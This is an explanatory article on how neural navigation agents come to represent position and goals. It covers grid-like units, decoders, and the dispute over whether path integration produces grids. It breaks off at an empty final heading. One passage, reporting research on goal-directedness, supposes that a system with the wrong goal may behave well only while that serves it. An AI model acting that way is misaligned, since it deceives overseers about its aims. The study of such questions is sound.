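# Self-location and goal-direction codes in deep reinforcement learning navigation agents

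## Navigation agents and the spatial signals researchers look for in them

A navigation agent is a computer program that learns to find its way through an environment, usually a simulated room, maze or house. At each step it receives an observation, such as an image from a simulated camera, and chooses a movement. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply only a reward, not a route or a map. The reward is a number the agent receives when it reaches, say, a marked square, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. The program is a neural network made of many simple units. Each unit computes a number, called its activity, from a weighted sum of other units' outputs, and training changes the weights.

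Some of these agents navigate flexibly. The grid-cell agent in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018) took shortcuts when they opened up. Such behaviour suggests that a network keeps track of where it is and where its goal is, and researchers test this by examining the network's internal activity. They have some idea what to look for because neuroscientists had already found cells with spatial firing patterns in rat brains.

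### Observation, state, policy and reward

Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. The environment sends an observation o′, which the agent combines with its internal state z and the action a it has just taken to compute a new state, z′ = SU(z, a, o′), where SU stands for "state update". A second function, the policy, uses the new state to choose the next action. Policies often return probabilities, for example 0.8 for a step forward and 0.1 for each turn, and the agent samples its action from them.

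Agents are trained to maximise their total reward over an episode, which is one complete run. Most methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so the quantity to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 at the end. An agent that takes 15 steps receives a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that takes 17 receives 0.84. In such a task, this small difference is the only incentive to take a short route.

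The value function gives the discounted reward that an agent can expect from its current state onwards. Many agents learn an estimate of it alongside the policy, because comparing actual with predicted reward makes the training signal less noisy. This estimate can mislead researchers looking for spatial signals. If the only reward is at the goal, value rises as the agent gets nearer, so a network can contain a signal that tracks distance to the goal without having anything like a map.

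Reward shapes an agent's weights during training. Researchers generally freeze the weights to study a finished agent, so where it heads depends on the policy it learned. That policy may not match what the designers intended when they set the reward. Agents also differ in how they find out which place is the goal. Some receive a description of it as an extra input, while others have to come across it and remember it.

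### Why the agent needs a memory

A navigation agent rarely sees its whole environment at once, so the current observation is often not enough to choose a move. The same view of a door may fit many places in a building, each of which calls for a different move, a problem Murphy discusses as perceptual aliasing. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a foraging agent that sees a window of 9 by 11 squares, about one per cent of its 96-by-96 arena, and has to find its way back to food it has left behind. When they replaced its network with one that responds only to the present input, performance fell markedly.

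In theory the ideal memory is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every situation the world might be in and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable". Feeding the network its last few observations together takes less computation, but loses anything older. A recurrent network is more powerful because it carries a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as its memory, from one time step to the next. The common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control how much old content to keep and how much new input to let in. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) recounts how Hausknecht and Stone put LSTM layers into a well-known game-playing agent in 2015. The new version performed better when the screen showed only part of the situation.

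Researchers do not specify what a recurrent navigation agent stores in its hidden state. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone whose readings of its destination's distance and bearing periodically drop out. During a dropout, the drone has to rely on information in its hidden state. That information could be the destination's coordinates or merely a tendency to keep flying as before, and either would be enough over a short enough gap. Researchers therefore need to test each agent separately to find out whether its hidden state contains a position.

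### Place cells, grid cells and head-direction cells

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats in a maze learn a "cognitive map" of it. The Nobel Assembly (2014) honoured John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser for finding cells that look like parts of one. Three cell types matter for the study of artificial agents:

- A place cell fires when the animal is in one particular region of its surroundings.
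- A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces one particular direction.
- A grid cell fires at many places, which form a repeating triangular lattice (the literature often calls it hexagonal) across the floor.

Place cells respond to more than the rat's current view. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, points out that they keep their preferred region whichever way the rat is facing, even when the lighting changes or landmarks are removed. Indoors, head-direction cells orient by local features rather than by magnetic north. If an experimenter moves the one conspicuous card on the wall of a familiar enclosure, the cells' preferred directions move with it.

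Researchers who study artificial networks borrow these descriptions. They call a unit place-like, grid-like or a heading unit when its activity, plotted against the agent's position or heading, shows the corresponding pattern. These names describe when a unit is active, not what it contributes to the agent's behaviour.

Much of the interest in grid cells comes from their link with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. An agent that turns by an angle ω and then moves a distance d must update its heading, ψ′ = ψ + ω, and then its position, x′ = x + d cos ψ′ and y′ = y + d sin ψ′. It needs no landmarks for this, but its errors accumulate, and heading errors are especially damaging. If a walker's estimated heading is off by five degrees, their estimated position will be off by nearly 0.9 metres after ten metres in a straight line. Animals correct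 for such errors, and Jeffery cites evidence that contact with the walls of an enclosure removes accumulated drift from grid cells.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why a lattice would suit path integration. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module share a lattice, each shifted relative to the others. A step north therefore always moves the activity from a given cell to the same neighbour, so one updating rule works everywhere in the room. Because each lattice repeats, several modules with different lattices are needed to distinguish positions that produce the same activity in a single module. Dorrell and Whittington regard the link to path integration as settled, partly because disrupting grid cells impairs animals on tasks that depend on it. It is less clear where the integration happens. *Grid cells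 accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, a study in mice, leaves open whether it happens in the grid cells themselves or upstream of them, and the same doubt applies to any artificial network in which a lattice is found.

### North or left

A goal's direction can be allocentric, meaning relative to the fixed frame of the environment (such as north), or egocentric, meaning relative to the agent's own body (such as left). If the agent faces east and the goal is due north, the goal is on its left. Once the agent turns to face north, the goal is straight ahead, though its allocentric direction has not changed. The egocentric direction equals the allocentric direction minus the agent's heading.

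That subtraction matters because many agents act in egocentric terms, by turning left or right or stepping forward. Such an agent can use a memory that the goal lies north only after the network combines it with a heading signal. The two frames are also easy to confuse in an experiment. If an agent faces north on every trial, "north" and "ahead" always coincide, and no analysis can separate them. *Disentangling reference frames in the neural compass* describes the same problem in research on human brains, where earlier studies generally left it unclear which frame a brain region used. In a task that separated the frames, two regions encoded whether the target was left, right, in front or behind, and not where it lay on the map.

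### Reading a network with a decoder

Few units in a trained network are as easy to interpret as a textbook place cell. Information about position may be spread over hundreds of units, so researchers train a decoder, or probe, which is a separate model that predicts some quantity from the network's activity without changing the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, gives the simplest form as ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the list of activities and ŷ is the decoder's estimate. Fitting the decoder means choosing the weights W and the offset b to make its estimates as accurate as possible.

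Researchers typically let a navigation agent move around and record its hidden state and true position at each step. They fit the decoder on some of these records and test it on others, because a flexible enough decoder can memorise the examples it was fitted to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used decoders that read 512 numbers at a time, fitting them on the first three quarters of each episode and testing them on the last quarter. They built separate decoders for allocentric and egocentric coordinates to see which could be decoded better from the hidden state.

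How researchers score a decoder depends on what it predicts. When it picks from several options, such as which room the agent is in, they usually report classification accuracy, the share of right answers. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the result of guessing. Sixty per cent is modest with two equally common rooms but striking with fifty. For a quantity such as distance, many studies report the correlation between decoded and true values, which is 1 when the values fall on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. A high correlation can hide large errors. For example, a decoder that always returned half the true distance would score 1. Simmons-Edler and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the typical size of the error and comparing it with that of a simple baseline.

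A good decoding score shows that the information can be extracted from the network's activity. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because a network can carry information that its later computation never uses. The decoder may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the quantity of interest. If the goal is always beside a window, for example, a decoder trained to find the goal may be detecting the window. To test whether the network uses a signal, researchers use an intervention, deliberately changing the internal activity to see whether behaviour changes.

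When Conrad and colleagues let an outside supervisor take over a drone's controls for a while, task information became harder to decode from the drone's hidden state, and collisions increased after the handover. The damaged memory could explain the extra collisions, but so could the change in flight path caused by the takeover, since a drone in an awkward position might collide more often even with its memory intact.

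### Did it not know, or was it going somewhere else?

Experimenters might move an agent to a far corner after it has found the goal earlier in the episode. The agent might then head in roughly the right direction, pass within a step of the goal, and keep walking.

An agent may walk past its goal for several reasons, all of which can produce the same path. Its hidden state may not retain the goal's location. Or it may retain the location accurately while the agent's estimate of its own position drifts, so that the estimate still places the agent some metres short of the goal. The network may also represent both locations correctly while the policy follows a habit that ignores them, such as keeping to the wall. Or the policy may take the goal into account but give more weight to something else that led to reward in training, such as a doorway or a particular corner.

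Here, an agent "knows" where the goal is if its internal state carries the goal's location in a form that the rest of the network can use. It "chooses" the goal if that information governs where it goes, so that changing the stored location would send it somewhere else. Decoding the goal's location from the internal state gives evidence about the first claim, but the second needs more. The most telling evidence comes from conflict trials, in which the agent heads somewhere other than the goal location its network encodes. One maze-solving network sometimes behaves this way.

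Murphy cites the "reward hypothesis", the idea that goals and purposes amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. On that view, the agent's goal is whatever earned reward in training, and walking past it is a mistake. This fairly describes what the designers asked for, but it doesn't help predict where this network will walk in a maze it has never seen. Such predictions are a large part of why people talk about goals.

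Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent has a goal, or which goal it has. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that persistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, and that an agent can act sensibly on a wrong picture of its surroundings. They tested this on a language model that moved through a grid it could see in full. On average, more than half of its wrong moves would have been right on the map that a decoder recovered from its internal activity. They also warn that a system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that serves it.

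An agent that cannot locate the goal needs better sensing or a better memory. The same improvements would make an agent that is heading for a different target reach that target more reliably, so it needs a different fix.

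## How a network learns to track its own position and heading

To head for a remembered place, an agent needs an estimate of its current position. In the grid-cell agent, this estimate comes from a separate network that Banino and colleagues first trained and studied on its own. The network's task was path integration from a known starting point, using only a stream of speeds and turns. After training, it did this fairly well. About a quarter of the units in one of its layers had also become active at places that formed a roughly triangular lattice, like grid cells in a rat, although the training objective did not specify a lattice.

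The researchers trained the network by supervised learning, without reward. The network had no goal to reach and did not choose its movements. A program generated the paths, and at every time step the researchers compared the network's outputs with the correct position and heading, then adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. The outputs track position because the researchers trained them to do so. The result does not show whether an agent trained by reward alone would also learn to track its position.

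### Speeds and turns go in

The paths came from a model of a foraging rodent in a square arena with walls 2.2 metres long. The simulated rat moved for 15 seconds at a time, varying its speed and direction at random. It slowed down and turned away when it came within three centimetres of a wall, and its paths covered the floor evenly over many runs.

At each step the network received the rat's forward speed and the sine and cosine of its angular velocity, or turning rate. Sine and cosine avoid the jump that occurs when an angle passes from 359 degrees back to 0. None of these inputs gives a compass direction, so the network had to compute the rat's heading from its turns.

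Speeds and turns reveal only how a position changes, so the network also needed a starting point. Banino and colleagues supplied one through the initial state of the recurrent layer, an LSTM with 128 units. Besides its hidden state m, which it passes on to the next layer, an LSTM carries a cell state l, which it keeps to itself. Both began as weighted sums of the true starting position and heading:

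l₀ = W₁c₀ + W₂h₀

m₀ = W₃c₀ + W₄h₀

Here c₀ and h₀ are the activities that a set of artificial place cells and head-direction cells would have at the starting point. Training adjusted the four sets of weights, W₁ to W₄, along with the rest of the network.

### Position and heading come out

The LSTM feeds a linear layer of 512 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the 128 LSTM outputs, adds an offset and passes the result on unchanged. The grid-like units appeared in this layer. During training, the researchers silenced a random half of the layer's units at every time step, a technique called dropout. Because any unit might be silenced at any step, dropout favours weights that spread information over many units.

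The linear layer feeds two groups of output units. One group of 256 units predicts the activities of the artificial place cells, and the other group of 12 predicts those of the head-direction cells. Each group applies a softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive values that add up to 1.

The linear layer has no memory and sends nothing back to the LSTM. Because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, a single set of weights from the LSTM to the outputs could replace the layer after training without changing any prediction. Speeds and turns must therefore be added up in the LSTM. The grid-like units come after the LSTM, in the part of the network that reads out the answer.

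### The artificial cells the network had to match

The researchers could have trained the network to output two coordinates and an angle. They chose to describe position and heading through artificial cells instead. Each place cell has a centre μᵢ, a random point in the arena that stays fixed throughout training. When the rat is at position x, the target activity of cell i is

cᵢ = exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

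where ‖x − μᵢ‖ is the distance from the rat to the cell's centre and σ sets how quickly activity falls off with distance. The sum in the denominator runs over all 256 cells, so the targets add up to 1.

In the main experiment σ was one centimetre, which is very narrow for this arena. If the 256 centres formed an even square grid, neighbours would be about 14 centimetres apart. If the rat is 5 centimetres from the nearest centre and 6 from the next, the formula makes the nearest cell about 245 times as active as the next cell. In practice, the place-cell target mostly identifies the nearest centre.

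The head-direction targets are broader. For a rat facing in direction φ, the target for a cell that prefers direction θᵢ is

hᵢ = exp(κ cos(φ − θᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(κ cos(φ − θⱼ))

with κ, which controls how sharply a cell is tuned, set to 20. The 12 preferred directions are random too, but suppose for simplicity that they are 30 degrees apart. A rat facing 10 degrees to one side of a cell's preferred direction is then 20 degrees from the next cell's. The first cell's target is about 0.70 and the second's about 0.29, so the pair together give the heading more finely than either would alone.

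Training minimises the cross-entropy between these targets and the network's predictions, yᵢ for the place cells and zⱼ for the head-direction cells:

L = −Σᵢ cᵢ log yᵢ − Σⱼ hⱼ log zⱼ

The loss is small when the network's predicted activity matches the targets. If one place cell has a target of nearly 1 and the network predicts 0.9 for it, the place part of the loss is about 0.1. If the network predicts 0.001, that part is about 6.9. Spreading the prediction evenly over all 256 cells gives about 5.5, so a confident wrong prediction can produce a higher loss than a uniform one.

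The researchers used backpropagation through time to compute how each weight affected the loss over blocks of 100 time steps. They made 300,000 rounds of small adjustments to the weights, using ten paths in each round, and capped the size of the adjustments to the weights between the linear layer and the outputs. Banino and colleagues note that such capping distorts the updates in a way that can keep training from getting stuck in a poor solution.

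The researchers defend their choice of targets on biological grounds. Place and head-direction cells lie close to grid cells in the brain and appear before mature grid cells in rat pups, so such signals could plausibly guide grid cell development. In a young rat, though, something has to produce those signals, whereas for the network, a formula computed them from the true position.

After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained network. The untrained network did slightly worse than always guessing the centre of the arena, which would give an average error of about 84 centimetres if the rat were equally likely to be anywhere. The trained network's error was a little more than the average spacing between place-cell centres.

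### Scoring a lattice

Because accurate position estimates do not show how the intermediate units represent position, the researchers mapped the activity of each unit in the linear layer. They divided the arena into 32 by 32 squares and averaged the unit's activity over all visits to each square. They then correlated each map with shifted copies of itself and plotted the correlation for every possible shift, producing a second map called an autocorrelogram. If a unit's active patches form a triangular lattice, shifting the map by one lattice step puts most patches on top of others, so the correlation is high. There are six such steps, 60 degrees apart, so six peaks surround the centre of the autocorrelogram.

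The gridness score measures how clearly this six-fold pattern stands out. Banino and colleagues cut a ring out of the autocorrelogram, leaving out its central peak, and rotated the ring in steps of 30 degrees. After each rotation they computed its correlation r with the unrotated ring. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees and fails to match after 30, 90 or 150, so the score is

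gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

Suppose a unit's correlations are 0.8 at 60 degrees and 0.7 at 120, and the highest correlation at the other three angles is 0.2. Its gridness is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.37 that the researchers used. The formula subtracts the highest correlation at those three angles from the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees, so one strong correlation isn't enough for a unit to pass. A square lattice scores low, often below zero, because it looks the same after a quarter turn and so has a high correlation at 90 degrees.

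The researchers repeated the calculation with wider and wider rings and kept the highest score. This allows for lattices of different sizes, but it also makes a map with no real pattern more likely to score well.

### Scoring headings and borders

For heading, the researchers sorted each unit's activity into 20 bins according to the direction the simulated rat was facing. They treated each bin as an arrow pointing in its direction αᵢ, with a length equal to the unit's average activity βᵢ in that bin, and combined the arrows:

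R = ‖Σᵢ βᵢ (cos αᵢ, sin αᵢ)‖ / Σᵢ βᵢ

A unit that is active in only one heading direction scores 1, and one that is equally active in all directions scores 0 because activity in opposite directions cancels. A unit with two equal and opposite preferred directions also scores 0, even though its activity depends heavily on heading, so this measure finds only units with a single dominant direction.

Border cells, which researchers have found in the same brain region as grid cells, fire along the edges of an enclosure. The border score compares a unit's average activity near each wall, bᵢ, with its average activity c in the middle of the arena:

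border score = maxᵢ (bᵢ − c) / (bᵢ + c)

"Near" means within three bins of the wall on a 20-by-20 map, or about 33 centimetres. The score is the highest value for any wall, so a unit needs to favour only one. A unit reaches the 0.50 threshold when it is three times as active along its preferred wall as in the middle.

### Where the thresholds come from

A few scattered patches of activity can look like part of a lattice by chance. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers shuffled each unit's map. They used an image-processing method to divide the map into patches, moved the peak of each patch to a random position, and rebuilt the surrounding activity as faithfully as they could. They scored 100 shuffled maps per unit and took the score that only 5% of them exceeded. Averaging these scores over units gave the thresholds of 0.37 for gridness and 0.50 for borders.

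As a check, they also scored units from 500 untrained networks. This gave lower thresholds, so they kept the stricter ones from the shuffled maps. The heading threshold, 0.47, came from a standard statistical test of whether directions are unevenly distributed. A unit with no heading preference would have about a 1% chance of passing it.

A unit that passes the gridness test has patches with more six-fold symmetry than randomly scattered patches usually have. It may still lack a clean triangular lattice, and researchers have since disputed whether these units should be compared with grid cells at all.

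### The units that passed

In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) passed the gridness test. 10.2% counted as heading units and 8.7% as border units, with some overlap between the types. A small number were place-like.

These percentages exceed chance by different amounts. If every map were no more orderly than its shuffled versions, about 5% of units, or 26, would pass the gridness test by chance, and the researchers found five times as many. They also found 52 heading units, compared with about five expected by chance. The margin is much smaller for border units, with about 45 passing and about 26 expected by chance.

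The lattices also varied in scale, which the researchers measured as the typical distance from the centre of the autocorrelogram to the six nearest peaks. Scales ranged from 28 to 115 centimetres and clustered around 47, 70 and 106, each about one and a half times the one before. The ratios between the scales of grid-cell modules in rodents fall in a similar range. When the researchers shuffled the scales 500 times, none of the shuffled sets was as clearly clustered as the real one. However, only about two lattice steps of 106 centimetres fit across a 2.2-metre arena, so the evidence for the largest lattices comes from only a few patches of activity.

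Grid-like units also appeared when the researchers trained the network in a circular arena, where they made up 21.9% of units. Their scales formed two clusters, at 58 and 96 centimetres, so the number of clusters differed between the two arena shapes.

Banino and colleagues then retrained the network 100 times, each time drawing new random starting weights and new preferred locations and directions for the artificial cells. Every run produced grid-like units, so the result was not a fluke of one training run. These units made up 23% of the layer on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. All 100 runs used the same architecture and training settings, however, so they do not show how much the lattices depend on those choices.

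Without dropout or a similar constraint, no grid-like units emerged. The researchers call such constraints critical and compare dropout to noise in the brain. A network would plausibly spread its position signal more widely if half its units could be switched off at any moment. That does not explain why the signal should form a triangular lattice, since many other patterns would also survive the loss.

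### The version inside the navigating agent

For the full agent, the researchers put the position-tracking network into a larger system that learns to reach goals by reinforcement learning. They tested it first in a simulated arena where the agent had to find an unmarked goal. The position-tracking network kept its basic design, with several changes:

| | On its own | Inside the agent |
|---|---|---|
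| Arena | 2.2 m square | 2.5 m square |
| Starting state | Set from the true position and heading | Zero |
| Motion inputs | Forward speed and turning | Forward speed, sideways speed and turning, with random noise |
| Visual input | None | Estimated place-cell and head-direction activities, 5% of the time |
| Units in linear layer | 512 | 256 |
| Average error after 15 s | 16 cm (untrained: 91 cm) | 12 cm (untrained: 88 cm) |
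| Grid-like units | 25.2% | 21.4% |

Path integration alone could not track the agent's position, because the simulator moved the agent to a random location each time it reached the goal. No sequence of speeds and turns corresponds to that jump, so a network relying on motion alone would keep updating its estimate from the goal. The researchers therefore trained a vision module to predict the activities of the artificial place and head-direction cells from the agent's camera image. The position-tracking network received these predictions one time in twenty, on average, and zeros otherwise. It learned to use them to reset its estimate after a jump and to correct drift caused by noise.

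The average error was 12 centimetres, compared with 16 for the original network, even though the motion signals were noisier. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different arenas and kinds of movement, but regular visual corrections would explain an improvement.

Reward still did not directly train the vision module or the position-tracking network. The researchers trained both on stored stretches of the agent's experience, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. Reward could influence this training only by changing where the agent went and hence which experiences were available. The targets still came from the simulator's record of the agent's true position and heading. After training, the agent no longer needed that record, and its policy network received the linear layer's activities as a description of where the agent was.

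In its announcement, DeepMind (2018), which built the agent, called the lattices "strikingly similar" to those of foraging mammals. Dorrell and Whittington are less enthusiastic, describing the units as "somewhat griddy" and mentioning the concern that smoothed random noise would look just as grid-like.

### A second network, with square grids

At about the same time, Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported lattices in a simpler network. It had 100 units, all connected to one another, and each unit's internal state xᵢ changed over time according to

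τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼuⱼ + Σₖ Vᵢₖ Iₖ + bᵢ + ξᵢ

The first term makes the state decay towards zero at a rate set by τ. The two sums add contributions from the activities uⱼ of the other units and from the external inputs Iₖ. The term bᵢ is a learned offset, and ξᵢ is random noise. A unit's activity is uᵢ = tanh(xᵢ), which lies between −1 and 1.

This network had an easier task in one respect, because its inputs were the animal's speed and direction of movement, so it did not have to work out its heading from turns. Its outputs were the animal's x and y coordinates, and training minimised the squared error in them. It was not trained to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells. This matters because, as Cueva and Wei point out, earlier models that derive grid cells from place cells do not explain how the place cells came to represent places.

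Many of the lattices that emerged in square arenas were rectangular, while those in triangular and hexagonal arenas were closer to triangular. Other units were active in parallel bands, along a wall, or in irregular patches. Cueva and Wei identified these types by examining the maps, without a gridness threshold, so they reported no percentage comparable to the 25.2%. Many of their square-arena lattices would probably have failed the gridness test, which penalises a pattern that matches itself after a quarter turn. The lattices also repeated only a few times and did not come in several scales.

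Here too, grid-like units depended on constraints unrelated to geometry. Cueva and Wei added noise to the units and set the speed input to zero much of the time, for example on 90% of steps, so that the network had to hold a position in memory despite the noise. They also penalised high activity, by analogy with the energy a real neuron uses to fire. When they removed either the noise or the penalty, the lattices did not appear. Other researchers had earlier trained an LSTM on navigation tasks and did not report any lattices. Together with the dropout result, this suggests that learning to track position is not enough to produce a lattice, and that the constraints on the network matter a great deal.

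Cueva and Wei also tracked how the units changed during training. Units active along a wall appeared first. Units with lattice-like activity developed later, from units whose early activity maps had resembled those of border units. Young rats show a similar order, with border cells present about two weeks after birth and mature grid cells at about four weeks.

The walls also helped the network limit its squared error, which grew steadily while the simulated animal stayed away from them and dropped after it met one. The network's only cue to a wall was the change in its movement inputs when the animal could go no further in one direction, since it received no touch or visual input. This cue was enough to keep the average error stable over runs at least 10,000 times longer than the 500-step runs used in training.

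Cueva and Wei suggest that their network's grids may have been square partly because it had only ever been in one enclosure, whereas laboratory rats have usually been in several. They propose checking whether rats raised in a single square enclosure also develop square lattices. The circular-arena result of Banino and colleagues does not fit easily with an explanation based on enclosure shape alone, because their network was also exposed to only one enclosure at a time and produced units that passed the gridness test in both enclosures.

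Dorrell and Whittington instead point to the network's design, specifically its use of coordinates rather than place cells as outputs, and its use of tanh, which allows negative activity even though a real neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. In one family of mathematical models they review, ruling out negative activity changes the best arrangement from a square lattice to a triangular one. But negative activity cannot fully explain the difference between the two 2018 networks, because the units in Banino and colleagues' linear layer could also be negative. The networks also differed in their outputs, inputs, constraints and the layer in which the lattices appeared, and comparing the two finished systems cannot separate the effects of these differences. Dorrell and Whittington conclude from later work that networks robustly learn grid cells when they have to track position, encode it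 well and keep their activity low and non-negative, though they add that the exact set of constraints needed is still unclear.

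## Whether grid-like units do the work of self-location

In the network that Banino and colleagues trained to track its position, about a quarter of the units in one layer came to resemble grid cells. Whether learning to path integrate produces grid-like units is a separate question from whether those units perform the path integration. A network could develop grid-like units as a by-product of tracking position some other way. Grid-like units could also be essential in the networks that have them, even if most networks path integrate without them.

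### Most networks that track position have no grid

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete examined how often path integration leads to grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of recurrent network, the training method, the amount of dropout and the outputs the network had to produce. They counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a gridness score above 0.8.

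Nearly 90% of the 11,000 networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those, or roughly 1,000, developed grid-like activity, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022).

The 10% figure depends on which settings the researchers chose to vary, so it is not a fixed property of path integration. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have raised the figure. But their threshold of 0.8 was about twice the one Banino and colleagues used. With a lower threshold, more networks would pass, but so would more maps that look regular by chance.

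The form of the output had the most influence on whether grids appeared. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, or a distance and an angle, did not develop grids. Networks trained to match place cells with simple bump-shaped (Gaussian) activity, the kind of target Banino and colleagues used, did not develop them either. Grids appeared with centre-surround targets, in which each artificial place cell is most active at its centre and suppressed in a ring around it. Cueva and Wei had obtained lattices from coordinates, and Banino and colleagues from simple bumps, but only with added constraints such as noise or dropout.

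Even centre-surround targets produced grids only in certain versions. Several earlier papers described the target as one Gaussian minus a wider one of equal height. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the accompanying code instead subtracted one softmax from another, which gives the two parts roughly equal totals. Networks trained on the target as described did not develop grids. The researchers then trained 1,086 networks on differences of Gaussians close to the softmax version. One matched the softmax version's gridness scores, but two others that differed from it only in their random starting point scored poorly.

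Real place cells are also less uniform than these targets, since many are active in several places and their active regions differ in size. Schaeffer and colleagues took the settings that produced grids best and gave each target cell a random number of active regions, four on average, with widths from 6 centimetres to 1 metre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

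Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had in effect built the lattice into the training targets. They argue that a team that did not already know about grid cells would have been very unlikely to discover them this way. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that because neural networks have so many parameters, getting them to reproduce a known result is not very surprising.

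### How a training target can contain a lattice

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), whose networks Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, explain how place-cell targets can contain a lattice even though each target cell in these experiments is active in only one place. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they analyse a layer of units that must reproduce the place-cell targets through a single set of weights.

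Let g be one unit's activity map, and let Σ record how similar the targets are at every pair of positions. Under simplifying assumptions, training changes the map according to

dg/dt = Σg − λg

where λ keeps the map from growing without limit. The patterns that Σ amplifies most grow fastest. If the similarity of the targets depends only on the displacement between two positions, those patterns are plane waves, which look like parallel stripes across the floor. How fast a wave grows depends on how strongly its wavelength is present in the profile of a single place-cell target.

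In a simple bump, the strongest component is uniform activity, which has no stripes at all. Subtracting a wider bump changes this. If the narrow bump has width σ₁, the wide one has width σ₂, and their totals are equal, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is proportional to

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

The uniform component, at k = 0, now cancels out. The strongest wave is the one with

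k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

For widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the wavelength, 2π/k, is about 78 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the width of the targets set the spacing of the grids, and that almost every network had only one spacing. Because the researchers choose the width, the spacing is not a prediction about the brain. However, these networks had centre-surround targets, so the result does not directly explain the three clusters of spacings that Banino and colleagues reported with simple bump-shaped targets.

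Stripes of the favoured wavelength grow equally well in every direction, so the wavelength alone doesn't select a lattice. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, the lattice is selected by requiring activity to be non-negative, which favours sets of three waves whose wave vectors sum to zero. Three vectors of equal length sum to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart, and stripes in those three directions add up to a triangular lattice.

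This derivation does not involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues tested the idea on an LSTM network like that of Banino and colleagues, on a simpler recurrent network, and on a network that received place-cell activity directly and did no path integration. Wide bump targets gave square lattices in all three. Centre-surround targets gave irregular repeating patterns, which became regular triangular lattices when the researchers also required non-negative activity. Grid-like units can therefore develop in a network that does no path integration, and most of the networks in the 2022 study learned to path integrate without developing them.

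### The argument over the targets

Sorscher and colleagues replied to the 2022 criticism later that year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) summarize and answer the reply's main points in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

Schaeffer and colleagues say the reply treated their criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning. They object instead that researchers chose an implausible target because it gave grids, then presented the grids as a natural result of learning to path integrate. They do not object to tuning itself, since deep learning always requires it.

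Sorscher and colleagues also replied that their theory already accounted for the 2022 results. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that the theory describes the wave content of the targets, and so supports their criticism. They add that it is incomplete even as an account of that content, because most networks trained on differences of Gaussians within the range where the theory allows grids did not develop them. Requiring non-negative activity, which should favour triangular lattices over square ones, raised the scores for both, but more for square lattices.

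The two groups disagree most directly about simple bump targets. Sorscher and colleagues maintained that these could produce lattices with the right settings, and released new code to show it. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the code and found that its lattices were square and its network was more complex than those Sorscher and colleagues had used earlier. Like the network of Banino and colleagues, it had an LSTM followed by a separate layer with 50% dropout. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices but left position tracking intact. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested bump widths from 5 to 50 centimetres in the simpler recurrent networks and found no lattices at any width.

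Finally, the reply argued that centre-surround targets reliably produce grids even if the targets' width changes, based on evidence from widths of 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested 8 to 20 centimetres, and when they repeated their test with networks as large as the reply's, small changes in width could still make the grids disappear.

The two groups agree on more than this exchange suggests. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues describes centre-surround outputs and non-negative activity as essential. They still disagree about whether path integration is responsible for the grids. Dorrell and Whittington think sensitivity to settings is not a fatal objection, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the targets a more serious problem, because simple bumps fit real place cells better than centre-surround profiles do.

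### Grid-like, or only smooth?

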